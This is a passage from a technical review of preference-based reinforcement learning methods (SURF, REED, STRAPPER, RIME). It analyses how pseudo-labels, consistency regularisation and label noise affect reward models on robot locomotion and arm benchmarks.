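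Park and colleagues had the opposite incentive, and they chose SURF's settings on the same kind of tasks they used to report its results. Metcalf and colleagues provide the best evidence of the five groups, since they ran the original settings ten times per task and reported every score. Their results also favour SURF more than those of the other three groups. None of the comparisons between SURF and PEBBLE used human teachers. This is common in the field. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors.

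### Predicting the next state

SURF uses unlabelled behaviour by predicting what the teacher would have preferred. Metcalf and colleagues use it to train the reward model on how the environment works, which doesn't require predicting preferences. Their method, REED, is based on the idea that people judge behaviour by its outcomes. A reward model that can identify which actions lead to similar outcomes should need fewer comparisons to learn which outcomes are good.

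The reward model embeds the state and the action separately, then combines them into a single embedding. A linear layer uses this embedding to predict the embedding of the next state, and another layer uses it to predict the reward. Before each session with the teacher, the program trains the next-state prediction on everything in the replay buffer. It then trains the reward prediction on the teacher's comparisons. With 50 comparisons, each between two 50-step clips, the teacher judges at most 5,000 steps, while the buffer eventually holds hundreds of thousands.

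Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for the prediction. If ŷ is the predicted embedding of the next state and y the actual one, the first loss is

−cos(ŷ, y),

which is lowest when the two point in the same direction. As in UDA, the program freezes the target y. The second loss is contrastive. It rewards the model for making ŷ more similar to the true next state than to other states in the same batch.

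The first loss failed on the robot arm when the model received physical quantities instead of images. In that setting, the states in the replay buffer are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, so the model could satisfy the loss by giving every state the same embedding and ignoring the action. The contrastive loss discourages this because the model can't pick out the true next state if all states have the same embedding.

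With 50 comparisons, the better of REED's two versions scored 0.66 on the walker, 0.83 on the quadruped and 0.70 on the cheetah, where SURF had scored 0.47, 0.48 and 0.55. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold saving, with REED performing as well with 50 comparisons as existing methods do with 500. That holds on the quadruped, where PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500 comparisons, but PEBBLE with 500 was still ahead on the walker, at 0.74, and on the cheetah, at 0.86. By the same interpolation as before, REED cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about seven on the walker and four on the cheetah, still a larger saving than SURF's. The 0.83 for REED on the quadruped comes from the full results. The paper's main table lists 0.31 for the contrastive version on that task and 0.83 for a rival method, and probably swaps the two.

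REED also changes the reward network, because PEBBLE's original network doesn't have separate embeddings for states and actions. Metcalf and colleagues tested the new network without the next-state prediction and concluded that the network change alone made no meaningful difference. Their results support this on the locomotion tasks but not on the robot arm tasks. The table shows results for the contrastive version of REED.

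| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | New network alone | REED | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

On the walker and the quadruped, the gain came from predicting the next state. On the arm with 2,500 comparisons, the new network did better without this prediction than with it. The version without prediction also did better than SURF, although it used no unlabelled data. A change in the network's design can therefore matter as much on these tasks as the choice of semi-supervised method.

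Muslimani and Taylor use unlabelled behaviour in an even simpler way. Random behaviour is almost always bad, so their method gives every step of it the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on these labels before the teacher answers anything. The agent then practises on the same data so that the teacher doesn't see only random movement. With 100 comparisons on the walker, this raised PEBBLE's return from 174 to 490, compared with 202 for SURF. The method also worked well with SURF on some arm tasks, raising the success rate for opening a drawer from 20% to 80%. A test with data from a fully trained agent confirmed that the method fails if the supposedly bad behaviour is good.

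One of REED's control experiments comes closer to isolating consistency than SURF's component tests do. Metcalf and colleagues wanted to know whether any extra training on unlabelled data would help as much as predicting the next state. For agents that see camera images, they replaced the prediction with a consistency loss, which trains the reward model to give similar embeddings to an image and a slightly altered copy, such as one cropped and resized. The loss acts on the reward model's image encoder and doesn't involve pseudo-labels. The table shows the results on the walker, with the cosine loss in the last two columns.

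| Comparisons | PEBBLE | With image consistency | With next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Image consistency quadrupled the score with 1,000 comparisons but made no difference with 50, where saving labels matters most. On the quadruped, it helped at every budget and raised the average from 0.29 to 0.50. Next-state prediction averaged 0.64. On the cheetah, neither loss brought the average above 0.10. The experiment changed the reward network along with the loss, so the network may account for some of the improvement over PEBBLE. It also enforced consistency between embeddings, whereas SURF enforces consistency between preferences.

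## When nearly identical behaviours deserve opposite preferences

Suppose three clips show a self-driving car. In clip A, it drives straight and safely. Clip B is the same except for one step, in which the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. In clip C, the car weaves but hits nobody. A person would prefer A to C, and C to B. The pairs (A, C) and (B, C) are almost identical, but their correct labels are opposite. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap and argue that it makes consistency regularisation unreliable for preferences.

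If an augmentation turns a pair like (A, C) into one like (B, C), consistency training pushes the model to give both the same answer when it should learn to tell them apart. The problem with the pair (A, B) is that an early reward model has seen few collisions, so it gives each clip a probability near one half of being preferred. If that prediction becomes a soft pseudo-label, the model learns to ignore the collision. SURF's confidence threshold would discard the pair, as would the filters that Liu and colleagues used in LEASE. This prevents the error, but the model can then learn that the collision matters only from the teacher's own comparisons.

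### Expansion and separation

Kang and colleagues base their argument on *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which explains how a model trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than the model that produced them. In this theory, two inputs are neighbours if augmentations can turn both into the same input. The theory makes two assumptions about neighbours.

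Expansion means that every small group of inputs has many neighbours in its own class. Formally, a class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class has

P(N(V)) ≥ min( c · P(V), 1 ),

where N(V) is the set together with its neighbours and P is the share of the class. With c = 5, any 4% of a class has a neighbourhood covering at least 20% of it. If the 4% have wrong pseudo-labels and the other 16% have correct ones, a model that has to treat neighbours alike fits the labels best by overruling the 4%.

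Separation means that augmentations rarely change the correct label. Let μ be an upper limit on the share of inputs with at least one altered copy that deserves a different label. If c is greater than 3, the model that best combines fitting the pseudo-labels with consistency satisfies

error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (pseudo-label error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

With c = 5 and 10% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the error bound is 5% when μ is zero, 10% when μ is 2%, and 30% when μ is 10%. Because the bound worsens gradually as μ grows, a few trapped pairs would do little damage. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the similarity trap rules out separation therefore depends on how common such pairs are.

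With preferences, μ is hard to keep small even without collisions. Few photographs lie halfway between a cat and a dog, but many pairs of clips have nearly equal returns, so a small alteration can reverse a flawless scripted teacher's preference. Fatal steps make this worse because adding or removing one changes the return greatly.

Kang and colleagues also argue that clips are vulnerable because they contain far fewer numbers than images. This isn't true of every image benchmark, since two 50-step clips of the walker contain 2,400 numbers describing its states and a CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072. What the numbers represent probably matters more than how many there are.

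### A crop that removes the collision

Scaling a state slightly won't usually create or remove a collision, but temporal cropping can. If clip B runs from step 0 to step 59 and the collision happens at step 57, a 45-step crop can start anywhere from step 0 to step 15, but it includes the collision only if it starts at step 13, 14 or 15. The other 13 of the 16 possible crops show only good driving, yet each keeps the label "worse than C". Across SURF's crop lengths of 45 to 55 steps, about 70% of random crops leave the collision out.

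On the full clip, the reward model can fit the label by giving the collision step a very low reward. If a crop leaves out the collision, the model can fit the label only by scoring straight driving below weaving. The same crop could have come from clip A, where its label would be "better than C". A and B are therefore neighbours in Wei and colleagues' sense, and they violate separation.

The damage depends partly on how often such clips occur. If one straight drive in 20 ends in a collision at step 57, about 4% of the crops that show only straight driving have the wrong label. The other 96% are labelled correctly, so the model still learns that straight driving is good. But it learns less about collisions, because most crops of clip B don't contain one.

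Whether a crop's label stays correct depends even more on how the reward is distributed over the clip. A collision at step 30 would appear in every crop. If clip B were worse than C by the same amount at every step, a crop of 45 steps would keep three quarters of the difference, and the label would be correct. The benchmark tasks are closer to the second case. On the locomotion tasks, each step earns between 0 and 1, so a single step can reverse the scripted teacher's preference only if the two returns are within 1 of each other. Meta-World's rewards also give credit throughout an attempt. A person who rejects a whole clip because of one moment would create many more trapped pairs than these teachers do.

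The usual reward model couldn't learn such a veto properly even without augmentation. Park and colleagues limit each step's reward to between −1 and 1. Clips A and B differ in one step, so their total rewards differ by at most 2, and A's lead over C plus C's lead over B can't exceed 2. If the model divides this equally, each lead is 1 and each correct answer gets a probability of 0.73. A must lead C by 4.60 to pass SURF's threshold of 0.99. B would then lead C by at least 2.60, and the model would give B, the clip with the collision, a probability of at least 0.93 of being preferred to C. The problem is smaller if the collision changes later states, because the penalty can then cover several steps.

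### Four methods on walking robots and robot arms

Kang and colleagues tested their idea by separately adding four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE. They used pseudo-labelling (as in SURF), a consistency penalty on the squared difference between two predictions, FixMatch, and Noisy Student. Noisy Student, a method from image classification, uses a teacher model to label the unlabelled pairs, trains a student model on altered inputs, and then makes the student the next teacher.

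Every method except pseudo-labelling trains the reward model for consistency, here using states scaled by a number between 0.995 and 1.005. A scripted teacher that made no mistakes gave 100 comparisons for the walker, 1,000 for the four-legged robot, 400 for opening a window and 2,000 for pressing a button. Each method had three runs per task.

All four methods outperformed PEBBLE on both locomotion tasks, but the three consistency methods did poorly on the two arm tasks. Kang and colleagues expect the similarity trap to be more common when a robot has to handle objects precisely and a slight difference in position can determine whether it succeeds.

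### Could so small a scaling reverse a preference?

The pattern fits the explanation, but the alteration seems too small to cause it. If a window handle is 60 cm from the origin, scaling moves it by at most 3 mm. If the gripper is 10 cm from the handle, scaling both positions by the same factor changes the distance between them by at most 0.5 mm. Meta-World typically allows a final error of several centimetres.

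Suppose for simplicity that a clip's return changes in proportion to its states. Scaling can then reverse a preference only if the two returns are within about 1% of each other, and it can't reverse any preference if both clips are multiplied by the same number. Some pairs will be that close, but a model makes only a small mistake if it gives each clip in such a pair a probability near one half.

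Metcalf and colleagues found that states on the arm tasks are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, but scaling a state by half a percent is still a small change compared with the differences between them. Two states of equal length with that similarity are about 0.45 of their length apart. The scaling moves a state by 0.005 of its length, about a ninetieth of that distance, so it would rarely turn one typical state into another.

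Results from larger alterations also count against the explanation. Park and colleagues scaled the walker's states by up to 20% in either direction, forty times the half-percent scaling, and still improved on PEBBLE. Kang and colleagues expect little harm on locomotion tasks like this one, but Park and colleagues also found that temporal cropping helped on Window Open with 400 comparisons, the same task and budget on which the consistency methods did poorly. Cropping can remove a quarter of a clip, so if trapped pairs were common on this task, it should have caused more trouble than scaling by half a percent.

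Alternatively, the penalty may have had almost no effect. If a model predicts a gap of 2.00 between two clips and scaling changes it to 2.02, the preference probability rises from 0.881 to 0.883. The squared difference is about 0.000004, compared with a cross-entropy loss of 0.13 on the same pair. The method would behave much like plain PEBBLE unless the reward model is much more sensitive to scaling than the true reward is, or the penalty has a very large weight. That could explain why the method did worse than pseudo-labelling on the arm tasks, but not why it improved on PEBBLE in locomotion.

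FixMatch's failure is harder to explain. The scaling is only half a percent, so its two copies are almost the same and it should behave like ordinary pseudo-labelling, which didn't have the same difficulty. Sohn and colleagues' image classifier collapsed when both copies were lightly altered, so the poor result on the arm may come from a badly suited augmentation instead of opposite labels.

Chance and differences between the tasks may also contribute. Success rates on the arm vary greatly between runs, as Muslimani and Taylor's wide confidence intervals showed. For the arm, Kang and colleagues also used smaller reward networks than for locomotion and measured success rates instead of returns. A small error in the learned reward could leave an arm just short of its goal, which counts as complete failure, but might only slow a walking robot slightly.

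Researchers could test this explanation directly. Because the scripted teacher's reward is known, they could estimate μ for each task and augmentation by altering many pairs, recalculating the returns and counting how often the preference reverses. They could also widen the scaling range on the arm tasks to see whether performance falls as more labels reverse. Kang and colleagues report neither test.

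### Peer regularisation

Kang and colleagues' method, STRAPPER, keeps consistency regularisation and adds a term that favours confident predictions. It trains a teacher model on the labelled pairs, uses the teacher's predicted probabilities as soft labels for the unlabelled pairs, and trains a student on both sets. The student then becomes the teacher. Liu and Guo (2019) designed the added term, peer regularisation, in *Peer Loss Functions* for classifiers trained on partly wrong labels.

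For each update, the program draws two further examples at random. It takes the pair of clips x₁ from one and the label y₂ from the other, and subtracts the loss on this mismatched combination:

L_peer = L_CR − E[ L(x₁, y₂) ].

Here L_CR is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs, including the consistency training. A label from an unrelated pair contains no information about x₁, so a model that fits it well has learned something useless, and the subtraction penalises this.

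The effect on confidence follows from a short calculation. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, showed that, on average, the random label can be replaced by the mean label ȳ in the data. Let P be the predicted probability that σ¹ is better and y the label. The loss for one pair becomes

−y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P) + ȳ ln P + (1 − ȳ) ln(1 − P) = −(y − ȳ) · ln( P / (1 − P) ).

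Under the Bradley-Terry model, the last logarithm is the gap R¹ − R⁰. Peer regularisation therefore replaces the curved cross-entropy loss with one that is linear in the gap. The order of clips in a pair is arbitrary, so ȳ is about one half. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the gap when σ¹ is labelled as better.

| Predicted probability of σ¹ | Cross-entropy alone | With peer regularisation |
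|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy stops pushing once the model is nearly certain, but peer regularisation keeps pushing with the same strength, so only the limit on each step's reward stops the reward gap from growing. With a soft pseudo-label of 0.6, cross-entropy settles at a probability of 0.6, while peer regularisation pushes towards certainty with a strength of 0.1. Cheng and colleagues gave the subtracted term an adjustable weight, which would make the effect gentler. At a weight of one half, a label of 0.6 leads to a probability of 0.7. Kang and colleagues fix the weight at one in their loss.

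They argue that this counteracts the blurring caused by consistency training and helps the model separate near-identical clips such as A and B. But greater confidence helps only if the model already prefers the right clip. If it gives A, the correct choice, a probability of 0.52 against B, the loss pushes the preference further towards A, but at 0.48 the loss pushes just as steadily towards B, the clip with the collision.

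### Errors concentrated on similar pairs

Peer regularisation can recover the right answer from imperfect labels when most of them are correct. If 30% of the labels on one kind of pair are wrong, the average label for the correct clip is 0.7, and the loss still pushes the model to prefer that clip. Liu and Guo proved that, under suitable conditions, their loss leads to the same best classifier as training on clean labels. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, not on the input.

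Kang and colleagues say that STRAPPER meets this condition because its errors come from the training process. Their own account of the trap suggests otherwise, since it predicts more errors on near-identical pairs than on clearly different ones. Experiments in *S-EPOA* (2024) show that people's errors aren't evenly spread either.

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, worked out what happens when the condition fails. If each clip of a pair is equally likely to be better and errors are equally common in both directions, their bound on the share of wrong predictions is

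4ε / (1 − 2e),

where e is the average error rate and ε is the average distance between a pair's own error rate and e. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong on nine tenths of the pairs and 60% are wrong on the remaining, trapped tenth. Then e is 0.105, ε is 0.099 and the bound is 50%, no better than guessing. If the same 10.5% of errors were spread evenly, the bound would be zero. This is a worst case, but the calculation above also shows the likely outcome for the trapped pairs. Their average label is 0.4, so peer regularisation pushes the model towards certainty in the wrong answer, while cross-entropy would settle at 0.4.

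*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) proved that peer loss usually pushes frequently seen examples towards the correct label, but has a substantial probability of pushing rare ones towards the wrong label. This is because the majority of a small number of labels can easily be wrong. At an error rate of 20%, the majority is wrong 20% of the time with one label, 10% with three and 1% with eleven. Fatal steps are probably rare in most recordings, so the pairs that peer regularisation is meant to help have the fewest labels to correct a mistake.

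In practice, peer loss can still help when label errors depend on the input. Zhu and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels on CIFAR-10, choosing the errors according to the image. Accuracy was 76.2% with ordinary cross-entropy, 83.3% with peer loss and 85.0% with their own correction for uneven errors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same three methods reached 41.2%, 47.2% and 63.2%, so correcting for uneven errors helped much more there.

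### What STRAPPER gained and lost

Kang and colleagues compared STRAPPER with SURF on four arm tasks: opening a window, a drawer and a door, and pressing a button. Both methods used temporal cropping. STRAPPER did better than SURF or about as well on each task, again with three runs. It differs from SURF in both its self-training and its peer regularisation, so the improvement doesn't show that the similarity trap was the problem. A useful control would add peer regularisation to SURF. If SURF improved by as much, the benefit would come from greater confidence in general rather than from repairing harm done by consistency training.

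On the walker and the four-legged robot, adding peer regularisation lowered performance. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences in behaviour rarely cause failure in locomotion, so the term had little to correct, and that it reduced exploration. The straight-line loss may also have contributed. It pushes the reward of each step towards 1 or −1, depending on whether similar steps appear more often in preferred or rejected clips. A mediocre walk and a good one could both end up with rewards near 1, leaving the agent little reason to improve. A robot arm only has to finish its task, so coarse rewards may harm it less. Even so, the paper's conclusion describes STRAPPER as consistently better than earlier methods on both locomotion and arm tasks.

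The test with unreliable teachers used only the walker. Some simulated teachers chose between clips with a probability that depended on β, a constant, times the difference in true return. For a difference of 2, such a teacher picks the better clip 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% when it is 0.1. Other teachers gave more weight to the end of a clip, reversed some answers at random, skipped pairs in which neither clip showed the desired behaviour, or rated close pairs as equal.

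As the noise increased, STRAPPER was more stable and performed better than PEBBLE, pseudo-labelling, the consistency penalty and Noisy Student. Having fewer comparisons hurt PEBBLE more than having worse ones, and STRAPPER reduced the loss from both. These results fit the theory behind peer loss, especially for the answers reversed at random. But this test used the walker, one of the two tasks on which peer regularisation had lowered performance with a flawless teacher, and the paper doesn't reconcile that drop with STRAPPER's lead over the same consistency methods here. Because the noise came from the simulated teachers, the test provides little evidence about errors caused by the similarity trap.

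### Later methods and the similarity trap

No one seems to have independently repeated the four-method comparison, and several later methods take the opposite approach to confidence. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning Via Aligned Experience Estimation*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) use label smoothing to stop the reward model from overfitting to a small number of comparisons. This lowers the target from 1, as Bai and colleagues later did in STAR. Xu and colleagues also guard against false confidence when they train language models on pseudo-labels, by refitting their calibration curve after every pass through the data. They use only the labelled comparisons for this, so the pseudo-labels can't directly make the model look more reliable than it is.

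These methods don't contradict Kang and colleagues' results on the arm, because none of them tests peer regularisation. They do suggest that pushing for confidence is risky when labels are scarce. Liu likewise treats label smoothing as safer for examples with few labels, and favours peer loss where many labels agree.

The similarity trap is a more direct problem for An and colleagues' penalty on preferences between a clip and its slightly shifted copy. The penalty helped on recordings of a hopping robot, but in the driving example it would do harm if the shifted clip included a collision that fell just outside the original. Whether it is better to assume that such clips are equally good depends on how often a few steps decide the outcome, which may differ between hopping and driving.

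VOTP offers indirect evidence about how common the similarity trap is on the benchmarks. It relies on visual resemblance, so it should fail wherever similar-looking clips often deserve opposite preferences. But its pseudo-labels were accurate on most of the datasets measured, and Luu and colleagues show examples from the drawer-opening task in which it labels new pairs correctly. The exception was sweeping an object into a hole, where a small difference in the object's path could decide whether it goes in. The trap may therefore be a serious problem on some arm tasks but not typical of them all.

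## What happens when some of the labels are wrong

SURF reduced the number of labels needed in experiments with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes, but people do make mistakes. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite realistic error rates of 5% to 38%. Pseudo-labels apply what the reward model has learned from the teacher to new pairs, so they can spread the teacher's mistakes too.

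### Scripted teachers with human weaknesses

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared a flawless scripted teacher with five others, each of which differs from it in one way:

- The mistake teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random, however large the difference between the clips.
- The stochastic teacher picks the better clip with the Bradley-Terry probability for the true rewards, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
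- The myopic teacher gives the last step of a clip full weight and multiplies the weight by 0.9 for each step further back.
- The skip teacher declines to answer if neither clip earns much reward.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same reward.

In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the myopic teacher's total weight. The skip and equal teachers use a threshold of 10% of the agent's average reward over the length of a clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If the walker averages a total reward of 600 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 30 in a 50-step clip, and the threshold is 3. The equal teacher then labels two clips a tie whenever their rewards differ by less than 3.

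PEBBLE did fairly well with the flawless, skip and equal teachers, but often poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Lee and colleagues show these results only as graphs, but Cheng and colleagues give numbers for four tasks in the paper that introduced RIME. The table gives PEBBLE's average over five runs with each teacher.

| Task | Flawless | Equal | Skip | Myopic | 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
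| Walker, return | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped, return | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button Press, success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.1% |
| Hammer, success rate | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, so comparing it with the others assumes that both experiments used the same number of human comparisons. If they did, getting 10% of the labels wrong cut the quadruped's return by more than half. Performance fell much less on the other tasks, and not at all on hammering. Cheng and colleagues write that an error rate of 10% can "dramatically degrade" performance, which fits the quadruped result better than the others.

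Ties and skipped pairs did no harm, and on the quadruped they raised the return by 20% to 25%. Lee and colleagues had found the same on that task. Letting people say they can't tell two clips apart may therefore be better than forcing them to guess.

### How one mistake spreads

A wrong label produces the largest gradient when the reward model already assigns a high probability to the correct answer. Rajaram and colleagues show that flipping a label reverses the gradient's direction and multiplies its size by P / (1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the correct answer. If P is 0.90, the gradient's size is 0.10 for a correct label and 0.90 for a wrong one.

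Wrong labels normally limit the model's confidence. If the teacher reverses a share ε of its answers on one kind of pair, the opposing pushes from correct and reversed labels cancel when P equals 1 − ε. The gap in summed reward then stays finite, as it does with STAR's softened targets. The gap is 2.20 at an error rate of 10% and 0.85 at 30%, while SURF's threshold of 0.99 requires 4.60. At either error rate, a reward model that exactly matched how often the teacher gives each answer would never pass the threshold, so SURF would give these pairs no pseudo-labels.

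Real reward models can be far more confident than this, because a network can memorise individual labels, especially where it has few of them. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 pairs of clips of the walker. A mistake could then spread as follows:

1. The teacher compares a shuffling walker with a crouching one and picks the crouching one by mistake. No other labelled pair shows this contrast.
2. Repeated training on this label widens the gap in favour of crouching until it reaches, say, 4.70, a probability of 0.991.
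3. SURF draws ten unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, so about ten of them show the same contrast. They pass the threshold and receive the same wrong label.
4. The reward model trains on cropped copies of these pairs. It is less certain about the shorter clips, so each pseudo-label pushes it further towards crouching.
5. The agent trains on the skewed rewards and crouches more often. Its new experience contains more such pairs, and the process returns to the third step.

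Now suppose the teacher labels a second pair of this kind correctly. In PEBBLE, the correct and wrong labels balance at a probability of 0.50. In SURF, the unlabelled loss has the same total weight as the labelled loss, so the pseudo-labels initially count like two more wrong labels and shift the balance to 0.75 in favour of crouching. But the pseudo-labels drop out once the probability falls below the threshold, which is above 0.75, so the model can return to 0.50. One correct label can therefore stop the error from spreading, but disagreement sampling rarely shows the teacher a pair on which all three reward models are confident.

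A teacher's random mistakes partly cancel out when there are many labels for the same kind of pair, but wrong pseudo-labels don't, because the same model produces them all. The chance that most labels for one kind of pair are wrong also grows faster than the error rate. With three labels, it is 3% at an error rate of 10% and 35% at an error rate of 40%.

### SURF and PEBBLE with random mistakes

Cheng and colleagues tested SURF with a teacher that reverses answers at random. They used six tasks, five error rates of up to 30% and ten runs per method at each rate, and kept SURF's original settings. They gave every method more comparisons at higher error rates, from 500 to 1,000 for the walker and from 20,000 to 80,000 for hammering. A person would need 67 to 111 hours to make 80,000 comparisons. The table shows averages over all five error rates.

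| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah, return | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped, return | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Button Press, success rate | 50% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into, success rate | 19% | 16% | 52% |
| Hammer, success rate | 26% | 11% | 42% |

SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. The differences on Button Press and Sweep Into are small compared with the variation between runs, but the others are substantial.

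Pseudo-labels can't be the only reason that wrong labels hurt methods designed to need fewer comparisons. The experiment included two other methods built on PEBBLE, RUNE and MRN, which don't use pseudo-labels. RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward models disagree, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic performs. Both also did worse than PEBBLE on every task. SURF did worst of the three on all the locomotion tasks but not on the arm tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing feedback efficiency has made methods too dependent on good feedback.

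The tables contain no result for SURF without errors, so they don't show how much of its deficit the errors caused. In Metcalf and colleagues' results with a flawless teacher and 500 comparisons, SURF was slightly ahead of PEBBLE on the walker and well ahead on the quadruped, so wrong labels probably explain most of its deficit on those two tasks. On the cheetah, SURF had only 65% of PEBBLE's score even with flawless labels, compared with 56% in the test with errors, so most of its deficit there probably has another cause.

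SURF's published commands appear to allow longer reward-model training, which could also have hurt SURF on the walker, where it lost the most. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so longer training gives them more opportunity to memorise those labels. If Cheng and colleagues used those commands, some of the damage may have come from the length of training rather than from the pseudo-labels.

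### Filtering and reversing suspect labels

RIME exploits the same tendency to find wrong labels. If the model has learned the general pattern but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions, the labels with the highest loss are probably wrong. Suppose the loss on a correct label never exceeds ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A reversed label has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least

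−ln( 1 − e^(−ρ) ) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If correct labels have a loss of at most ρ = 0.5, a wrong label has a loss of at least 0.93. RIME estimates ρ from the previous update, adds a margin that shrinks during training, and leaves out labels whose loss exceeds the resulting threshold. The exception is labels with a loss above 6.91, which RIME reverses and keeps for training. RIME also trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during the exploration phase, so that the model doesn't start the first session with random weights.

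A loss of 6.91 means the model gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.001, so the reversed label is a pseudo-label with a confidence of 0.999, the stricter of SURF's two thresholds. At an error rate of 30%, removing the reversal step from RIME lowered the walker's return from 741 to 693 and the success rate on Button Press from 80% to 51%. Confident pseudo-labels can evidently help even with an unreliable teacher, at least when the program also discards suspect labels. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether adding their filter to SURF makes its pseudo-labels useful again.

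Even a simple filter, which drops a fixed share of the labels with the highest loss, raised PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press from 22% to 74% at the same error rate. Label smoothing, which Bai and colleagues use against overconfidence, reached only 28%. Lee and colleagues had also found that it barely helped against wrong labels. Smoothing softens every label equally, so it can't separate the wrong ones from the rest.

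Filtering doesn't restore the information that mistakes destroy. With 500 comparisons on the walker, RIME's return fell from 909 at an error rate of 10% to 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons brought it back to 741. Information theory gives a sense of the cost. An answer that is wrong at random with probability ε carries at most

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. That is 1 bit for a flawless answer, 0.53 at an error rate of 10%, 0.28 at 20%, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. By this measure, eight answers at an error rate of 30% are worth about one flawless answer. A loss of that size would outweigh the sixfold saving that Park and colleagues reported for opening a window.

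### Mistakes that depend on the clips

Random reversal is a crude model of human error, since people rarely confuse a walking robot with one that has fallen over. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) designed teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips. Some err mostly on pairs of similar clips, some on pairs that differ greatly in how hard the robot drives its joints, and some on pairs for which the reward model predicts nearly equal rewards. Several combine two of these rules.

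Mistakes on close pairs are harder to filter out. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.80, so the loss barely separates them. On the cheetah task with 30% of the labels wrong, RIME's return was 473 when the mistakes were random and 182 when they fell on pairs the reward model was unsure about. In most of the tests, including 94% of those on the cheetah, RIME did not come first among the four methods.

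SURF was often the worst of the four on the cheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that SURF amplifies the teacher's errors by creating more labels with its own reward model. They also ran SURF and PEBBLE on five other tasks, which allows a wider check of this explanation. The table shows returns with random mistakes, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives PEBBLE's return first and SURF's second. The budget for each task was the same at every error rate, unlike in the RIME experiments.

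| Task | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 864 / 716 | 563 / 424 | 535 / 93 | 127 / 46 |
| Cheetah | 635 / 396 | 584 / 340 | 466 / 201 | 234 / 71 |
| Quadruped | 268 / 201 | 175 / 145 | 130 / 105 | 98 / 67 |
| Sweep Into | 850 / 1,432 | 217 / 493 | 115 / 179 | 37 / 27 |
| Hammer | 2,478 / 2,080 | 1,608 / 1,631 | 437 / 1,016 | 468 / 447 |
| Button Press | 2,216 / 2,790 | 1,103 / 1,442 | 259 / 709 | 237 / 156 |

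If SURF amplifies errors, it should fall further behind PEBBLE as the error rate rises. This happened on the cheetah, where SURF's return as a percentage of PEBBLE's fell steadily from 62% at an error rate of 10% to 30% at an error rate of 40%. On the walker, the percentage fell from 83% at an error rate of 10% to 17% at an error rate of 30%. On the quadruped, the percentage changed little.

On the arm tasks, SURF did better than PEBBLE in eight of the nine comparisons at error rates of 10% to 30%. Results with the other kinds of mistake were similar. Each task had 32 cases, covering eight kinds of mistake at four error rates. SURF beat PEBBLE in 2 cases on the walker, 2 on the cheetah and 15 on the quadruped, but in 18 on Sweep Into, 18 on Hammer and 26 on Button Press. Many of these differences are small, and the runs varied widely.

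The arm results conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, most clearly on hammering. One group measured returns and the other measured success rates, so a method could earn more reward for approaching the nail without driving it in more often. Li and colleagues also used RIME's code and say they pretrained the reward model in all their environments, which may have changed how the baselines performed.

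The number of labels may explain why SURF coped better on the arm than on locomotion. The walker and cheetah had 1,000 comparisons each, while the arm tasks had 20,000 or 80,000. With so many labels, most kinds of pair would have at least some correct ones, so there would be fewer confident mistakes to spread. Cropping may also help, since a wrong label is harder to memorise when its clips keep changing. Neither group tested SURF's two parts separately with wrong labels.

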